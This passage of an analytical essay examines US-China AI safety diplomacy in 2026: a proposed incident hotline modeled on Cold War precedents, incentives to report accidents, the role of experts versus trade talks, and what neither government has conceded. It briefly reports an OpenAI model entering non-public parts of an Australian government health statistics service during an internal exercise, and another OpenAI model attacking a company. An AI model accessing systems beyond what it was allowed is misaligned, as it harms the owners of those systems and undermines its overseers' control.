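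American and Soviet negotiators were more specific. Their 1971 agreement required each government to notify the other at once of any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. AI accidents are harder to define because they are much more common and most are harmless. If companies reported every strange thing their models did, officials would soon stop reading the reports.

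A recent accident shows how the channel might be used. OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, Chinese officials might well have suspected American spies, and an early warning from Washington could have helped.

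Washington might not have sent the warning, because a government that reports an accident also reveals a weakness. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance that its rival will mistake the accident for an attack, which would cause it 100 units of harm. The expected harm from silence is then 10 units. If a warning would prevent the mistake but cause 4 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, the government should send it. But if it fears that the rival will use the warning as an excuse for sanctions, the expected harm from warning may rise to 12 units, and it will keep quiet.

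So the governments need to agree on how to respond as well as when to call. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, thinks they have agreed on neither. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Even a well-designed hotline fails if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary.

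### What neither government has given up

Bessent wants the dialogue to cover checks on advanced models before their release, but the Chinese summary of the September agreement did not list such checks. Neither government's text limits the size of the models companies may train or how soon they may release them, so the two countries have not agreed to slow down. In the worked example of a race, each country did better by racing, whatever the other did. An emergency line does not change that incentive, though it may make an accident during the race less likely to end in a conflict.

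They also disagree about who should make the rules. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump's statement the next day about joint safety rules is hard to reconcile with his warning, unless he objects to global rules but not to rules made by the two countries. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said on 28 September that the United Nations should play the central role, and offered to continue the dialogue with the United States, Xinhua reported.

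Other American plans leave China out. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about it on 16 November, Mao Ning criticised "closed and exclusive small circles" (China News Service, 2026, translated).

Bessent does not think cooperation on safety should affect the competition. He said American laboratories needed to stay ahead, and that their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also said the competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. Keeping the two separate made the agreements easier to reach, because neither government had to choose between safety and winning. But it also rules out the measures that would do the most to slow a race, such as limits on training, because those would affect who wins.

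### Did the experts cause any of this?

Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua had been discussing AI and international security for more than four years before the officials met in Geneva, and both groups covered some of the same subjects. In May 2026, Xiao proposed better communication about major AI incidents, and in September the governments agreed to a channel for it. But this is weak evidence that the experts influenced the governments, because an emergency line is an obvious idea with a famous precedent, and Bessent could have thought of it on his own.

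The September agreement contains none of the work we might expect if experts had shaped it closely, such as definitions, thresholds or a list of tests. According to *How the U.S. and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander proposed in July that scientists and engineers join the official talks. They would have had little need to recommend this if experts were already running the talks.

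Trade diplomacy explains the timing better. Trump and Xi made all three of their 2026 agreements at summits where trade was a main subject, and the U.S. Treasury secretary pressed for the incident channel during talks with Chinese trade negotiators. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* suggests that Xi talked of strategic stability in May to prolong the trade truce and hold off new tariffs and export controls. An agreement on AI safety may have appealed to both leaders partly because it let them announce a success without lowering a tariff.

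But trade cannot be the whole explanation, because Biden and Xi reached the Geneva and Lima agreements without a trade deal and while the United States was tightening chip controls. Two American presidents who disagreed on most other issues both found AI risk worth discussing with China. Events probably also contributed to the September agreement. That summer, an OpenAI model had attacked another company, and in the weeks before the agreement, prominent people in technology and politics had called for stricter regulation.

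Some Americans support the talks for reasons that have little to do with cooperation. Former officials argued in July that the talks would give the United States insight into China's progress and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can presumably learn about American weaknesses too. The talks may still be useful, since Cold War negotiators also collected intelligence. But a government's willingness to attend does not show that it trusts the other side or plans to restrain itself.

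Most likely, leaders decided when to talk, for reasons that included trade, and fear of accidents gave them something to discuss. The experts' best chance of influence is still ahead, because officials writing rules for the channel will need definitions and tests, and the experts have some ready. Pugwash worked on a similar timescale, as the treaty came eight years after the Udaipur paper. But its scientists could keep meeting during those years, while some leading Chinese AI researchers now need permission to travel.

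Shared danger has produced more official agreements on AI than shared profit, though profit has produced more everyday exchange. American companies run Chinese models and Chinese companies have trained on American chips, often without any agreement between the governments. Neither danger nor profit has led a government to give up much. The United States made its biggest concession in 2025, when it postponed the rule on Chinese subsidiaries because its supply of rare earths was under threat. The American chip rule of 16 November 2026 broke none of the agreements on AI safety, because they do not limit either country's chips or models.
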